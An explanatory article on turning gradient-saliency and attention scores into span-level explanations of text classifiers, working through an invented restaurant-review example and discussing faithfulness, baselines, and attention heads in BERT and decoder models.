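# Gradient saliency and attention weights as span-level explanations of text classifiers

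## What a span-level explanation of a text classifier is

A text classifier is a model that assigns a label to a piece of writing, such as "positive" for a restaurant review or "toxic" for a forum post. A span-level explanation highlights stretches of the text and presents them as the parts that mattered most to one such decision. Luo, Ivison and colleagues (2021), in *Local Interpretations for Explainable Natural Language Processing*, class this as a local explanation because it covers a single decision rather than the model's general behaviour. They call the highlighted material a rationale, describe rationales as short, coherent phrases, and add that a good one should lead to the same prediction as the full text.

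Most highlights are made from numerical scores. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (Sarpong and Commey, 2026) describes a feature-attribution method as one that divides the credit for a prediction among the parts of the input, giving each part one number. For text, the parts are usually tokens, which are the words, parts of words and punctuation marks that a model reads. Many classifiers provide two kinds of token score with little computation. Gradient saliency comes from the derivative of the class score with respect to each token, and attention weights come from an averaging step in the model. Both give scores for individual tokens, so someone must decide how to combine the scores and where to draw the boundaries to get a span, meaning one or more adjacent tokens treated as a unit.

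### From tokens to a label

The model first looks up an embedding for each token, which is a list of numbers learned in training. At this stage "food" has the same embedding in every review. Further layers convert each embedding into a contextual representation, which also carries information from the surrounding text, so "food" after "superb" and "food" after "cold" now have different representations. *The elephant in the interpretability room* (Bastings and Filippova, 2020) describes the typical classifier in research on attention as explanation. This classifier builds its contextual representations with a bidirectional LSTM, a network that processes the text once in each direction, and then applies a single attention layer.

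An attention layer computes a weighted average of token representations. It uses learned parameters to calculate a positive number from each token's representation, then divides that number by the total for all tokens. The results are the attention weights, which add up to 1. The layer multiplies each representation by its weight and sums the products to produce one vector for the whole text. Transformers, which include current language models, repeat this operation across many layers, so getting one attention weight per token requires choosing among the layers' weights or merging them.

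The classifier computes a logit for each class from the averaged vector. A logit is a raw score with no upper or lower limit. A two-way decision needs only one logit, z, which the formula p = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)) turns into a probability. A logit of 0 gives a probability of 0.5, and any logit above 0 gives the label "positive". Explanations often target the logit rather than the probability. *Interpreto* (2025), which presents a software library for explaining transformers, makes logits the default because softmax, the function that converts several logits into probabilities, makes each class's probability depend on the logits of all the classes. A token can then raise one class's probability just by lowering another class's logit.

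### A small invented classifier

The following invented classifier is small enough to work through by hand. Its input is the review "Slow service but superb food .", where the full stop is a separate token. Each token has a value, the logit the classifier would give if all the attention fell on that token. In a real classifier with a linear final step, the value is the product of the token's contextual representation and the output weights.

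| Token | Unnormalised attention | Attention weight | Value | Weight × value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slow | 2 | 0.2 | −2 | −0.4 |
| service | 1 | 0.1 | 0 | 0 |
| but | 1 | 0.1 | 0 | 0 |
| superb | 2 | 0.2 | 4 | 0.8 |
| food | 1 | 0.1 | 3 | 0.3 |
| . | 3 | 0.3 | 1 | 0.3 |
| Total | 10 | 1.0 | | 1.0 |

The logit for "positive" is 1.0, the attention-weighted average of the values, which corresponds to a probability of 0.73. The spans to rank are "Slow service", "but", "superb food" and the full stop.

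Most readers would name "superb food" as the reason for the label. The full stop is awkward because it has the largest attention weight and a positive value of its own. Real models can behave this way too. Bastings and Filippova note that the representations an attention layer averages may already include information from other tokens, so the representation at a full stop may contain much information about the words before it.

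A gradient measures how fast an output changes when one input changes slightly and the others stay fixed. In the same example, if the value of "superb" rises from 4 to 4.1, the logit rises from 1.00 to 1.02, a slope of 0.2. This slope equals the attention weight of "superb" only because the value alone changed. Gradient saliency instead uses the slope with respect to the token's embedding. A small change to the embedding can alter the value of "superb", its share of the attention and the representations of its neighbours, and the gradient adds up the effects of all these changes on the logit. An embedding contains many numbers, so each token gets a vector of slopes, which different gradient methods reduce to a single score in different ways.

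### Why phrases and not isolated tokens

Single tokens can mislead when the meaning depends on how they combine. Huang and Chan (2026), in *Faithfulness Evaluation for Decoder-only LLM Attributions with Controlled Retained Information*, show a long film review that a language model labels negative. The decisive words are "very little positive". Several of the methods they compared tended to mark "positive", which on its own suggests the opposite label, or a token close to it, while their own method marked the phrase. They chose the example to illustrate their method, so it does not show how common the problem is.

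Readers also group words whether or not the explanation does. In *Neighboring Words Affect Human Interpretation of Saliency Explanations*, Jacovi, Schuff and colleagues (2023) showed 100 crowdworkers Wikipedia sentences with each word shaded by its supposed importance to a fact-checking model. The crowdworkers rated, from 1 to 7, how important a given word had been to the model. Their ratings depended on the shading of adjacent words as well as the word's own. When the shading was random, ratings moved towards the level shown for a left neighbour that formed a phrase with the rated word, as "New" does with "York", and away from the level shown for unrelated neighbours. When the shading came from a real attribution method, neighbours still affected the ratings, but the pattern of left and right influence changed. Readers therefore don't interpret each token's score independently, which is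 a reason to decide how tokens are grouped, and to state the grouping, before showing them the scores.

In *What You Read is What You Classify*, Berman, Merritt and colleagues (2026) object that existing methods highlight tokens that are far apart or spread small scores over many tokens. They trained a second network to produce masks over the input, with a penalty for abrupt changes between neighbouring tokens. They tested it on DNA, so its benefit for prose has not been shown. In a study of fake-review detection, *Leveraging Mental Models for Human-Centered Explanations*, Naveed, Shajalal and colleagues (2026) asked 166 people to compare word highlights with written explanations. Participants rated the written version more understandable, with an average of 1.31 on a scale from −2 to +2 where positive numbers favour it, and they often found the highlights arbitrary. The study did not include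 phrase highlights, which would still lack the stated reason that some participants asked for.

The right length for a span depends on the task and the text, and longer is not always better. *SemEval-2021 Task 5* (Pavlopoulos, Sorensen and colleagues, 2021) was a competition to locate the toxic parts of forum posts, with reference spans marked by crowdworkers. Most of those spans were single words such as "stupid" and "idiot", and phrases such as "white trash" were less common. A method that always returns five adjacent tokens would do badly on such posts.

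### Faithfulness and plausibility

A highlight can be judged by its faithfulness, which is how accurately it reflects what the model used to reach its output, and by its plausibility, which is how well it matches what people find convincing or would mark themselves. In *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, Jacovi and Goldberg (2020) illustrate the difference with an invented system that highlights random content words when the model's answer is correct and random punctuation marks when the answer is wrong. Users soon learn to accept answers with sensible-looking highlights and make better decisions as a result, even though the highlights have nothing to do with how the model reached its answer. On the restaurant review, such a system might well mark "superb food", and users couldn't tell that it had chosen the words at random.

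Real readers can make this kind of error. In the deception-detection experiments of *On Human Predictions with Explanations and Predictions of Machine Learning Models* (2018), randomly highlighted words significantly raised people's trust in the machine's predictions. Jacovi and Goldberg conclude that human judgement of an explanation measures plausibility and should not be used to test faithfulness. An explanation can also be faithful but implausible. In the invented classifier, the full stop supplies 0.3 of the logit of 1.0, so highlighting it would be faithful to the model, but most readers would think the highlight was a mistake.

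Faithfulness is harder to measure than to define, because nobody can observe a model's decision process directly and compare the explanation with it. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) describes the available tests as proxies that rest on different assumptions and whose conclusions can vary across tasks and models. Explanations from different methods also disagree. Sarpong and Commey report that Krishna and colleagues compared six attribution methods on four tasks and found a median rank correlation below 0.5 between two explanations of the same prediction. Methods that disagree this much cannot all be right about which tokens mattered most, unless "mattered" means something different for each. Jacovi and Goldberg expect no method to be faithful on every input, and propose asking how faithful a method is for a given model, task or kind of input.

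Which property matters more depends on who is using the explanation. A developer often wants to find a spurious cue, a pattern that accompanies a label in the training data but is irrelevant to the task. *Why Should I Trust You?* (2016) describes a classifier that separated newsgroup posts about Christianity from posts about atheism with 94% accuracy on held-out data. Explanations highlighted words such as "Posting", "Host" and "Re". "Posting" occurred in 22% of the training examples, and 99% of those were in the atheism class. Highlighting a religious term instead would have been more plausible, but it would have hidden the classifier's reliance on these irrelevant words.

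Inspecting the training data cannot replace a faithful explanation of the model. In *UNMASK*, Ravuru and Srivastava (2026) found that the word "never" is associated with the label "contradiction" in a standard dataset of sentence pairs, with an odds ratio of 2.86, but they note that this does not prove that a model trained on the data relies on the word. To test for reliance, they edit a suspected pattern out of the text, keep the meaning relevant to the label, and measure the change in the model's probability. On that dataset, the test confirmed nine of ten candidate patterns for BERT and six for RoBERTa, so two models trained on the same examples relied on different patterns. Faithfulness therefore comes first for a developer. Bastings and Filippova take the same view, because a model's behavior need not match human intuition.

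Pavlopoulos and colleagues expect highlights to help content moderators find the objectionable part of a long post, and approve or reject the system's decision more easily. Calabrese, Neves and colleagues (2024), in *Explainability and Hate Speech*, tested whether explanations made 25 professional moderators at Snapchat faster. Spans tagged with their role, such as the target of the abuse or a dehumanising comparison, cut the average time of about 18 seconds per post by 1.34 seconds, or 7.4%, with no significant change in accuracy. A general statement of the policy rule saved no time. Human annotators tagged the spans, because the best available model reached an F1 score (a combined measure of precision and recall) of only 53%. The experiment therefore shows how much correct, labelled spans help moderators, but not whether gradient or attention highlights would help.

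A moderator who uses highlights to locate abuse needs spans that a careful person would also mark, regardless of which parts of the text the classifier used. Faithfulness matters when the moderator treats the highlight as the system's reason for the label and uses it to decide whether to trust that label. Jacovi and Goldberg illustrate this with a judge who sees a prediction of reoffending together with its explanation. They argue that a convincing but false explanation may be the worst case.

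### From token scores to tested spans

Building and checking a span-level explanation takes four steps, in this order:

1. Score the tokens, with gradients or with attention weights. The review yields six scores.
2. Combine the scores within each candidate span, which leaves one number each for "Slow service", "but", "superb food" and the full stop.
3. Choose which spans to show, and how many.
4. Test the chosen spans, either against spans that people have marked, which measures plausibility, or against the classifier's own behaviour, for instance by deleting "superb food" and seeing how far the probability moves from 0.73.

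## Computing gradient saliency, and what it measures

To compute gradient saliency, one runs the classifier as usual to get the logits, then picks one number to explain. Backpropagation, the procedure that computes derivatives during training, works back from that number through the layers to the embeddings. This gives each token a vector of derivatives, which a formula reduces to a single score. Bastings and Filippova note that computing the derivative takes one line of code in a framework such as TensorFlow, and that gradient methods typically take into account the whole path from embeddings to output.

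The calculation stops at the embeddings because a derivative requires values that can change by small amounts. The numbers in the embedding of "superb" can change by 0.01, but the token itself can't. The calculation can also stop at a later layer, but the scores are then harder to assign to tokens. Hou and Castanon (2023) explain in *Decoding Layer Saliency in Language Transformers* that later representations mix in other tokens, so a high score at the fourth position no longer reflects the fourth token alone. They still prefer the later layers because earlier research on BERT found them the most specific to the task, and they use the model's own word-prediction component to map the scores back onto tokens.

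### Choosing the output to explain

Gradient saliency can explain a class's logit, its probability, or a contrast between two classes. In the invented classifier, explaining the probability instead of the logit multiplies every gradient by p(1 − p), the slope of the probability with respect to the logit, without changing their ranking. This factor is 0.20 at the review's probability of 0.73. At a logit of 6 it would be about 0.002, so the scores would almost vanish even though the classifier might be relying on the same words.

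With several classes, the ranking can change too. Lerma and Lucas (2023), in *Pre or Post-Softmax Scores in Gradient-based Attribution Methods, What is Best?*, consider an input that raises every class's logit by the same amount. Such an input can have a large logit gradient without affecting any probability. They also show that two networks can give identical probabilities but have very different logit gradients, since adding the same quantity to every logit doesn't change the softmax output. They therefore recommend explaining probabilities in general, and logits for methods whose gradients vanish when the classifier is confident. Their case is mostly mathematical, however, and in tests with planted cues, *A Backdoor-based Explainable AI Benchmark for High Fidelity Evaluation of Attributions* (2024) found that explaining logits located the cues better.

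Explaining the contrast between two outputs avoids both problems. Yin and Neubig (2022), in *Interpreting Language Models with Contrastive Explanations*, explain why a language model predicts one word, the target, instead of another, the foil. *Explaining How Transformers Use Context to Build Predictions* (2023) expresses such a contrast as the difference between the two logits. Anything that raises both logits by the same amount cancels out, and the difference does not level off as the probability approaches 1. For two classes, the difference equals the log-odds, log(p / (1 − p)). The invented classifier's single logit is already the log-odds, so its gradient explains why the classifier predicts "positive" rather than "negative".

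*Elucidating the Design Space of LM Data Attribution* (2026) gives a related identity for any number of classes: the gradient of a class's log-probability is 1 − p times the gradient of its log-odds. The paper is about tracing outputs to training examples, but the identity concerns only the logits, so it also applies to token scores. The gradient of the probability has a further factor of p. Within one text, gradients of the probability, the log-probability and the log-odds therefore rank the tokens in the same order. These factors vary from text to text, however, so the choice of gradient affects averages over a dataset and which tokens exceed a fixed highlighting threshold.

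### Four formulas

Let x_i be the embedding of token i and g_i the gradient of the chosen output with respect to x_i. The dot in the table is the dot product, the sum of the products of matching entries.

| Method | Calculation for token i | What it measures |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient norm | √(g_i · g_i) | How fast the output can change if the embedding moves slightly in the most effective direction |
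| Gradient × input | g_i · x_i | A first-order estimate of how much the output would fall if the embedding shrank to zero |
| Integrated gradients | (x_i − b_i) · (average of g_i on the straight line from b to x) | The token's share of the difference between the output for the text and the output for a baseline b |
| SmoothGrad | Average of g_i over copies of x with random noise added | The typical slope near the text instead of the slope at one point |

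SmoothGrad produces a vector, which still needs a norm or a dot product to become a single score. The other three methods give a score directly.

In the restaurant review, let each token's embedding have two numbers, where the first is the natural logarithm of its unnormalised attention and the second is its value. The embedding is then (0.69, 4) for "superb" and (0.69, −2) for "Slow". If a token has attention weight a and value v, and the logit is z, the logit's slope is a(v − z) with respect to the first number and a with respect to the second. Here z = 1.0 and both tokens have weight 0.2, so the gradient is (0.2 × 3, 0.2) = (0.6, 0.2) for "superb" and (0.2 × −3, 0.2) = (−0.6, 0.2) for "Slow".

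| Token | Embedding | Gradient | Gradient norm | Gradient × input |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slow | (0.69, −2) | (−0.6, 0.2) | 0.63 | −0.82 |
| service | (0, 0) | (−0.1, 0.1) | 0.14 | 0 |
| but | (0, 0) | (−0.1, 0.1) | 0.14 | 0 |
| superb | (0.69, 4) | (0.6, 0.2) | 0.63 | 1.22 |
| food | (0, 3) | (0.2, 0.1) | 0.22 | 0.30 |
| . | (1.10, 1) | (0, 0.3) | 0.30 | 0.30 |

The gradient norm ranks "Slow" and "superb" equal. The value of "Slow" is 3 below the current logit of 1.0 and the value of "superb" is 3 above it, so extra attention on "Slow" lowers the logit as fast as extra attention on "superb" raises it. The two gradients point in opposite directions but have the same norm. A highlight based on the norm would mark both words in the same colour as reasons for a positive label, even though "Slow" is a complaint.

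Gradient × input gives "Slow" and "superb" opposite signs. For "Slow" the dot product is 0.69 × −0.6 plus −2 × 0.2, or −0.82. For "superb" it is 0.69 × 0.6 plus 4 × 0.2, or 1.22. If we explained the "negative" output instead, every signed score would change sign and the norms would not change.

### Sensitivity and contribution

Bastings and Filippova distinguish a model's sensitivity to a token from the token's effect on the prediction, which they call saliency. Gradients alone measure sensitivity, or how much the output changes when the input changes. Gradient × input and integrated gradients estimate the marginal effect of the token actually present. "Contribution" is a clearer name for this effect, because people use "gradient saliency" for both kinds of score.

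*Towards better understanding of gradient-based attribution methods for Deep Neural Networks* (Ancona et al., 2017) illustrates the difference with two investments. Each dollar in the first grows to $1.05 over ten years, and each dollar in the second grows to $10. Someone deciding where to put the next dollar should compare the slopes, 1.05 and 10, and choose the second. But suppose someone put $100,000 in the first and $1,000 in the second, and wants to know where the final $115,000 came from. They should multiply each slope by the amount invested, which gives $105,000 from the first and $10,000 from the second. The first investment contributed more, even though its slope is lower.

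Highlighting words to explain why a review got its label implies that those words contributed to the label. Sensitivity suits a different task, such as finding the words where a small change could most easily alter the decision. Ancona and colleagues left plain saliency maps, which use the absolute value of the gradient, out of their comparison because absolute values cannot separate evidence for a class from evidence against it.

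The sign can be wrong, however. On Inception V3, a large image classifier, Ancona and colleagues found that all the gradient-based methods they tested predicted poorly whether a feature would raise or lower the output. In *SmoothGrad*, Smilkov, Thorat and colleagues (2017) got clearer pictures by taking absolute values on photographs, where a dark ball on a light background and a light ball on a dark one can produce opposite signs for the same object. Text has no close equivalent of inverted colours, and sentiment depends heavily on whether a word makes a review more positive or more negative, so discarding the sign usually does more harm than good for reviews.

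### Saturation and integrated gradients

A gradient describes the model's behaviour only very close to the input text, where the output may be flat even if it rose steeply on the way there. This flattening is called saturation. Sarpong and Commey give the example of 1 − e^(−5x), which rises by 0.993 between x = 0 and x = 1, close to its limit of 1, but has a slope of only 0.034 at x = 1. The gradient and gradient × input are both 0.034 at that point, so both would make the input look nearly irrelevant. A classifier can saturate in the same way on a review full of praise. Once several words have pushed the output close to its maximum, a small change to any one of them makes little difference. Explaining the logit instead of the probability avoids the flattening caused by the final conversion to a probability, but units inside the network can also saturate.

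Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, proposed integrated gradients to deal with this. The method starts from a baseline b, an input meant to carry no information, and moves in a straight line to the real input x. In practice it takes m small steps, computes the gradient after each one, and averages:

score of token i = (x_i − b_i) · (1/m) × [sum over k = 1, …, m of g_i at b + (k/m)(x − b)]

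All the embeddings move together along the path from the baseline to the text. The scores include gradients from the whole path, so they reflect its steep part even if the end is flat. With enough steps, the scores add up to the output for the text minus the output for the baseline, a property called completeness. On Sarpong and Commey's function, the single input receives the full 0.993.

For the restaurant review, the baseline is the all-zero embedding for every token. The six attention weights are then equal and every value is 0, so the logit starts at 0 and the scores must add up to its final value, 1.0. They are −0.57 for "Slow", 0 for "service", 0 for "but", 0.94 for "superb", 0.40 for "food" and 0.23 for the full stop. "Food" now scores above the full stop, whereas gradient × input ties them at 0.30. The scores differ because attention is spread evenly at the start of the path, where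 "food" has a weight of 0.17 instead of its final 0.1 and the full stop has 0.17 instead of 0.3. The gradient × input scores also add up to 1.0, but only because of the numbers in this example, since gradient × input guarantees such a total only for linear models.

Sundararajan and colleagues also applied the method to a classifier that predicts what type of answer a question calls for. "How many" scored highly for numeric answers, as it should. The method also showed that the classifier treated the name "charles" as a cue for yes-or-no questions, an undesirable correlation.

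They report that 20 to 300 steps usually bring the sum within 5% of its correct value, and they advise checking the sum and adding steps if it is off. Their translation model needed 100 to 1,000 steps. Huang and Chan used 16 steps for the Llama and Mistral language models to limit memory use. Poor scores from so few steps may come from the coarse approximation as well as from the method, and comparing the sum with the expected difference would help separate these causes.

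### The choice of baseline

Integrated gradients measure a difference from a baseline, and nothing in a text determines what the baseline should be. Sundararajan and colleagues recommend the all-zero embedding for text. They admit that it corresponds to no real input, but argue that training tends to give unimportant words short embeddings, so zero represents unimportance. Bastings and Filippova mention another option, which is to repeat the embedding of the mask token that some models use for hidden words.

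Suppose the baseline for the restaurant review were six full stops. Every value is then 1 and the baseline's logit is 1.0, the same as the review's, so the scores add up to zero. "Superb" drops from 0.94 to 0.44 and "Slow" moves from −0.57 to −0.44. "Service" and "but" move from 0 to −0.07 each, and the full stop gets exactly 0 because it is the same as its baseline. Sundararajan and colleagues would reject this baseline because they want one with a neutral prediction. The scores still correctly describe what makes the review different from a row of full stops, though that is an odd comparison to make.

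The effect can be larger in real models. Sarpong and Commey report that Sturmfels and colleagues found cases where switching from a zero baseline to an average-input baseline changed the sign of most features' scores. They consider this a failure only when researchers don't state the baseline or present their scores as the only correct answer.

Gradient × input also has an implicit baseline of zero. "Service" and "but" score 0 only because their embeddings are (0, 0), although the classifier's gradients there are not zero. Smilkov and colleagues describe the same problem in images, where a black ball can never appear in the saliency map if black pixels have the value 0. The position of zero depends partly on arbitrary modelling choices. For example, doubling all six unnormalised attentions leaves every attention weight and the logit unchanged, but adds 0.69 to the first number in each embedding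 and raises the gradient × input score of "superb" from 1.22 to 1.63.

Even with a fixed baseline, the credit can be divided in more than one way, because different routes from the baseline to the text give the same total but different shares. Sundararajan and colleagues discuss a function that returns the smaller of two inputs. When the inputs go from (0, 0) to (1, 3), integrated gradients give all the credit to the first, while averaging over the orders in which the inputs could change gives each of them half. They call a preference between the two results somewhat subjective, but argue for the straight-line route because it treats interchangeable inputs alike. Lundstrom and Razaviyayn (2023), in *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method*, note that later work found counterexamples to the original uniqueness claims, and they prove uniqueness under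 other sets of conditions. Integrated gradients are therefore a well-motivated choice for anyone who accepts those conditions, but other choices are possible.

### Noisy gradients and SmoothGrad

Many networks are piecewise linear, so their gradient is constant within each piece and jumps at the border with the next. Two inputs that produce almost the same output can therefore have quite different gradients. Smilkov and colleagues found that one pixel's derivative changed sharply along a path between two images that look identical to a person, even though the model classified every point on the path correctly. Sarpong and Commey add that the problem grows with depth, until gradients in deep networks resemble random noise.

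SmoothGrad reduces these fluctuations by averaging the gradients of n copies of the input, each with random noise added. Smilkov and colleagues found that noise of 10% to 20% of the range of pixel values worked well, and that using more than 50 copies made little visible difference. They judged the results by eye and considered their maps more coherent than those from plain and integrated gradients. Cleaner maps are not necessarily more faithful, and they acknowledge that a noisy map might accurately describe what the network does.

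SmoothGrad has since become common for text as well. *Re-Examining Human Annotations for Interpretable NLP* (Chiang and Lee, 2022) lists it among the widely used ways to score words. For text, SmoothGrad adds noise to the embeddings. There is no particular reason to use the noise percentages recommended for pixels there, and a noisy embedding generally doesn't match any word.

Averaging the gradient vectors before taking the norm lets opposite slopes cancel, whereas averaging their norms does not. Sarpong and Commey show that the signed average is exactly the gradient of a smoothed version of the model, while an average of absolute values is not the gradient of any smoothed model. If a paper reports "SmoothGrad" scores without stating the order of these steps, the scores are ambiguous.

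### What a gradient says about removing a word

People often read a token's score as the amount by which the output would fall without that token. Gradient × input estimates this by extending the slope at the text in a straight line as far as the zero embedding. The estimate is exact if the model is linear, but attention makes even the small invented classifier nonlinear, as deleting one token at a time shows:

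| Deleted token | Logit afterwards | Actual fall | Gradient × input | Integrated gradients, zero baseline |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slow | 1.75 | −0.75 | −0.82 | −0.57 |
| service | 1.11 | −0.11 | 0 | 0 |
| but | 1.11 | −0.11 | 0 | 0 |
| superb | 0.25 | 0.75 | 1.22 | 0.94 |
| food | 0.78 | 0.22 | 0.30 | 0.40 |
| . | 1.00 | 0 | 0.30 | 0.23 |

A negative fall means that deleting the token raises the logit. Both methods rank "superb" first and give "Slow" the right sign, but they overstate the effect of "superb". Both also give the full stop a clearly positive score, although deleting it changes nothing because its attention passes to the other five tokens, whose weighted average is also 1.0. "Service" and "but" show the opposite error. They score 0, although deleting either one raises the logit, because its attention then goes to tokens with an average value above zero.

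Ancona and colleagues prove that none of the methods they compare, including gradient × input and integrated gradients, can match the effect of removing every possible set of features unless the model behaves linearly, because one number per feature cannot record how features interact. All the methods agreed on a shallow sentiment classifier trained on film reviews, which was nearly linear because each word contributed more or less independently of its context. Most current text classifiers are transformers, which are designed to make a word's effect depend on its context, so for them a gradient score is at best a quick guess at the effect of a deletion.

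### Prompted decoder models

Many classifiers are now language models that receive an instruction and a text, and reply with a label. These models are decoders, which generate one token at a time and compute a logit for every vocabulary token at each step. They have no separate output for a label such as "positive". *Cross-Layer Discrete Concept Discovery for Interpreting Language Models* (2025) explains the logit of the predicted class for BERT and RoBERTa. For LLaMA and Qwen, it has the model answer with a single token such as "0" or "1", and traces that token's logit back to the prompt embeddings. Huang and Chan also explain the logit of the generated label word.

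A label can have several spellings, since capital letters or a leading space often produce a different token. *Misaligned Clinical Risk Classification and Cost Asymmetry in Open-Weight Large Language Models* (2026) therefore adds up the probabilities of the chosen variants of HIGH, does the same for LOW, and explains the log of the ratio of the two sums. This contrast has the advantages of a logit difference and does not depend on which spelling the model gives the most probability. The paper multiplies the gradient by the token's representation at every layer, so its scores for later layers are subject to the uncertainty Hou and Castanon describe about which token a position represents.

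Some labels take more than one token. *Aligning What LLMs Do and Say* (2025) explains the sum of the log-probabilities of all the tokens in an answer. Each token's part of that gradient is multiplied by 1 − p, where p is the token's probability, by the identity from *Elucidating the Design Space of LM Data Attribution*. If a label's first token has a probability of 0.6 and its second has 0.99, the factors are 0.4 and 0.01, so the scores will mostly reflect the first token. This is sensible if the first token determines the label. If the model is almost certain of every token, all the scores become tiny, and log-odds are the better choice.

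The same paper leaves punctuation and formatting tokens out of its scores to reduce noise. On the restaurant review, that filter would remove the full stop and its score of 0.30. The highlight would look more sensible, but if a model stored information at punctuation marks, the filter would hide that.

The prompt adds tokens that receive scores along with the review, and these may include the words "positive" and "negative" from the instruction. Dropping the added tokens afterwards makes the display cleaner, but the remaining scores no longer add up to the total that integrated gradients guarantee.

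When the model writes out its reasoning before the label, the label's gradient can also miss some of the input's influence. *Explaining the Reasoning of Large Language Models Using Attribution Graphs* (2025) treats each generated token as a separate classification, whose input is the prompt plus everything the model has written so far. If the model first writes that the customer praised the food, the gradient for the label may fall mainly on that sentence and only weakly on "superb food" in the review. The review influenced that sentence, but choosing a token is a discrete step with no derivative, so the label's gradient doesn't include this influence. Recovering it requires also scoring how much the review's tokens influenced each token of the reasoning.

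Computing these scores requires access to the model's weights, so Huang and Chan used openly available models. If a model returns only text, only its developer can compute the scores.

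## Computing attention scores, and what they measure

A classifier with a single attention layer over a recurrent encoder computes one attention weight per token as it classifies, so a script only needs to save them. A display that marks the token with the largest weight would mark the full stop in the restaurant review.

A token's contribution to the logit depends on its value as well as its attention weight. Multiplying the two ranks "superb" first, counts "Slow" against the label and gives the full stop the same contribution as "food". These products add up exactly to the logit because the invented classifier computes the logit directly from the weighted average. A transformer has many attention layers with other operations in between, so it is harder to choose which weights to use and to convert them into contributions.

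### Choosing a layer, a head and a query

In a transformer, every token has its own set of attention weights. The model computes three vectors from each token's representation: a query, a key and a value. To update token i, it compares the query of i with the key of every token j:

weight of j for i = exp(q_i · k_j / √d) / [sum of exp(q_i · k_m / √d) over all tokens m]

Here d is the number of entries in a key vector. The new representation of i combines the values in proportion to these weights. An attention head does this calculation with its own learned parameters, and each layer runs several heads in parallel.

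*What Does BERT Look At?* (Clark, Khandelwal and colleagues, 2019) studied the base version of BERT, a transformer on which many text classifiers build. It has 12 layers of 12 heads each. BERT adds a classification token at the start of the text and a separator token at the end, and a classifier built on BERT predicts the label from the classification token's final representation. With these two additions, the restaurant review would have eight tokens. Each of the 144 heads would produce an 8 × 8 grid of weights, and an explanation has to turn the resulting 9,216 weights into six scores.

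Each row of a grid holds the weights for one query. Muscato, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Disagreeing Rationales*, compared two ways of using the rows. If A_{j,i} is the weight of token i in row j, and c is the classification token, the two scores for token i are:

- A_{c,i}, the weight in the classification token's row
- (A_{1,i} + … + A_{n,i}) / n, the average over all n rows

The average worked better on English hate speech, and the single row worked better on Portuguese. The attention had also been trained to match words that people marked, so the result may not hold for an ordinary classifier.

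In the last layer, averaging also includes rows that cannot affect the label, because the classifier uses only the classification token's output from that layer. *Learning to Explain* (Mihaila, 2026) takes two sets of weights from BERT's last layer, the classification token's weights on ordinary tokens and the ordinary tokens' weights on the classification token. It trains a small network on them to predict which words people would mark. The ordinary tokens' weights may help with that prediction, but they did not affect BERT's label.

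Prompted decoder models predict the label from the last position of the prompt, so that position's row is the natural choice. Averaging over rows is riskier for decoders because each token can attend only to itself and the tokens before it. If every token in a six-token text spread its attention evenly over the tokens available to it, the first token would receive an average of 0.41 and the last 0.03, whatever the words were. Abnar and Zuidema (2020), in *Quantifying Attention Flow in Transformers*, warn of this bias towards early tokens in decoders and recommend correcting for the range of tokens available at each position.

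Whether attention weights rise or fall with a token's effect on the prediction can depend on the layer. Abnar and Zuidema trained a six-layer transformer to predict whether the missing verb in a sentence should be singular or plural. They replaced each token in turn with a marker for an unknown word and measured how much the probability of the correct answer changed. The rank correlation between these changes and the classification token's attention weights was 0.69 in the first layer, −0.11 in the third and 0.29 in the last, with wide variation between sentences.

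The last layer is still a common choice. *A Multi-Dimensional Evaluation of Explainability in Media Bias Detection* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) uses it for its simplest attention score. In *Revealing the Dark Secrets of BERT*, Kovaleva, Romanov and colleagues (2019) fine-tuned BERT on seven language tasks, and on six of them attention changed most in the last two layers. This suggests that those layers hold task-specific information, which is one argument for using the last layer. However, a transformer's residual connections add each layer's input to its output, so whatever the classification token collected in earlier layers can pass through the last layer without showing up in its attention weights.

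Attention scores can come from a single head or from an average over heads. Muscato and colleagues used head 7 of layer 8 for one training method and head 12 of layer 12 for another, while Abnar and Zuidema averaged all the heads in each layer. Averaging mixes heads that do very different things. Clark and colleagues found one head that linked determiners such as "the" to their nouns with 94% accuracy, and another that linked direct objects to their verbs with 87% accuracy. Kovaleva and colleagues estimated that at most 32% to 61% of heads, depending on the task, had varied patterns that might reflect the content of the text. The others followed fixed patterns, such as giving most of their weight to adjacent tokens or to a separator.

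An average can also hide which heads the classifier uses. "Superb" would have an average weight of 0.2 if one head gave it 0.4 and the other gave it 0, even if later layers didn't use the output of the head that gave it 0.4. Kovaleva and colleagues found that switching off attention in certain heads improved BERT's performance by up to 3.2 percentage points, so a head's weights can be large without helping the classifier.

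### What a weight leaves out

An attention weight has no sign and does not refer to any class. "Slow" and "superb" both have a weight of 0.2, and the weights would be the same if we explained the "negative" output instead. Ghaeini, Fern and Tadepalli (2018) illustrate this in *Interpreting Recurrent and Attention-Based Neural Models* with a recurrent model that decides how two sentences are related. They paired "A kid is playing in the garden" with three other sentences. The model correctly labelled one pair a contradiction, one neutral and one an entailment, but its attention maps for the three pairs were fairly similar.

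They also compared a small and a large version of the model on the sentences "Mary ordered a book from amazon" and "A man ordered a book". Only the large version recognised the contradiction, but the two models' attention maps again looked alike. These are chosen examples, so they don't show how often attention maps look alike when the models' decisions differ.

An attention layer produces weights even if the label has nothing to do with the text. In *Evaluating Human Alignment and Model Faithfulness of LLM Rationale*, Fayyaz, Yin and colleagues (2024) computed attention scores for Llama and Mistral models that classified sentence pairs. Before fine-tuning, the models' accuracy was close to chance, and they tended to give a single label regardless of the input. If a label's logit did not depend on the text at all, its gradient would be zero, but the attention weights would still add up to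 1.

The mixing of tokens in later representations also affects the attention weights. Abnar and Zuidema found that the weights in their model were almost uniform above the third layer. They attribute this to mixing, because when all the representations carry similar information, it makes little difference which positions get more weight.

These gaps are part of a wider dispute over whether attention weights explain a model's predictions. *Interpreting Deep Learning Models in Natural Language Processing* (2021) reviews the dispute, and *Is Attention Interpretable?* (2019) contributed tests that set attention weights to zero.

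### Separators and punctuation

The full stop's high rank in the invented classifier closely resembles a pattern in BERT. Clark and colleagues ran 1,000 Wikipedia passages through BERT and found that separator tokens received more than half of the attention in layers 6 to 10. Most passages had 128 tokens, two of them separators, so evenly spread attention would have given separators about 1/64 of the total. Early layers gave high attention to the classification token, and the deepest layers gave high attention to full stops and commas.

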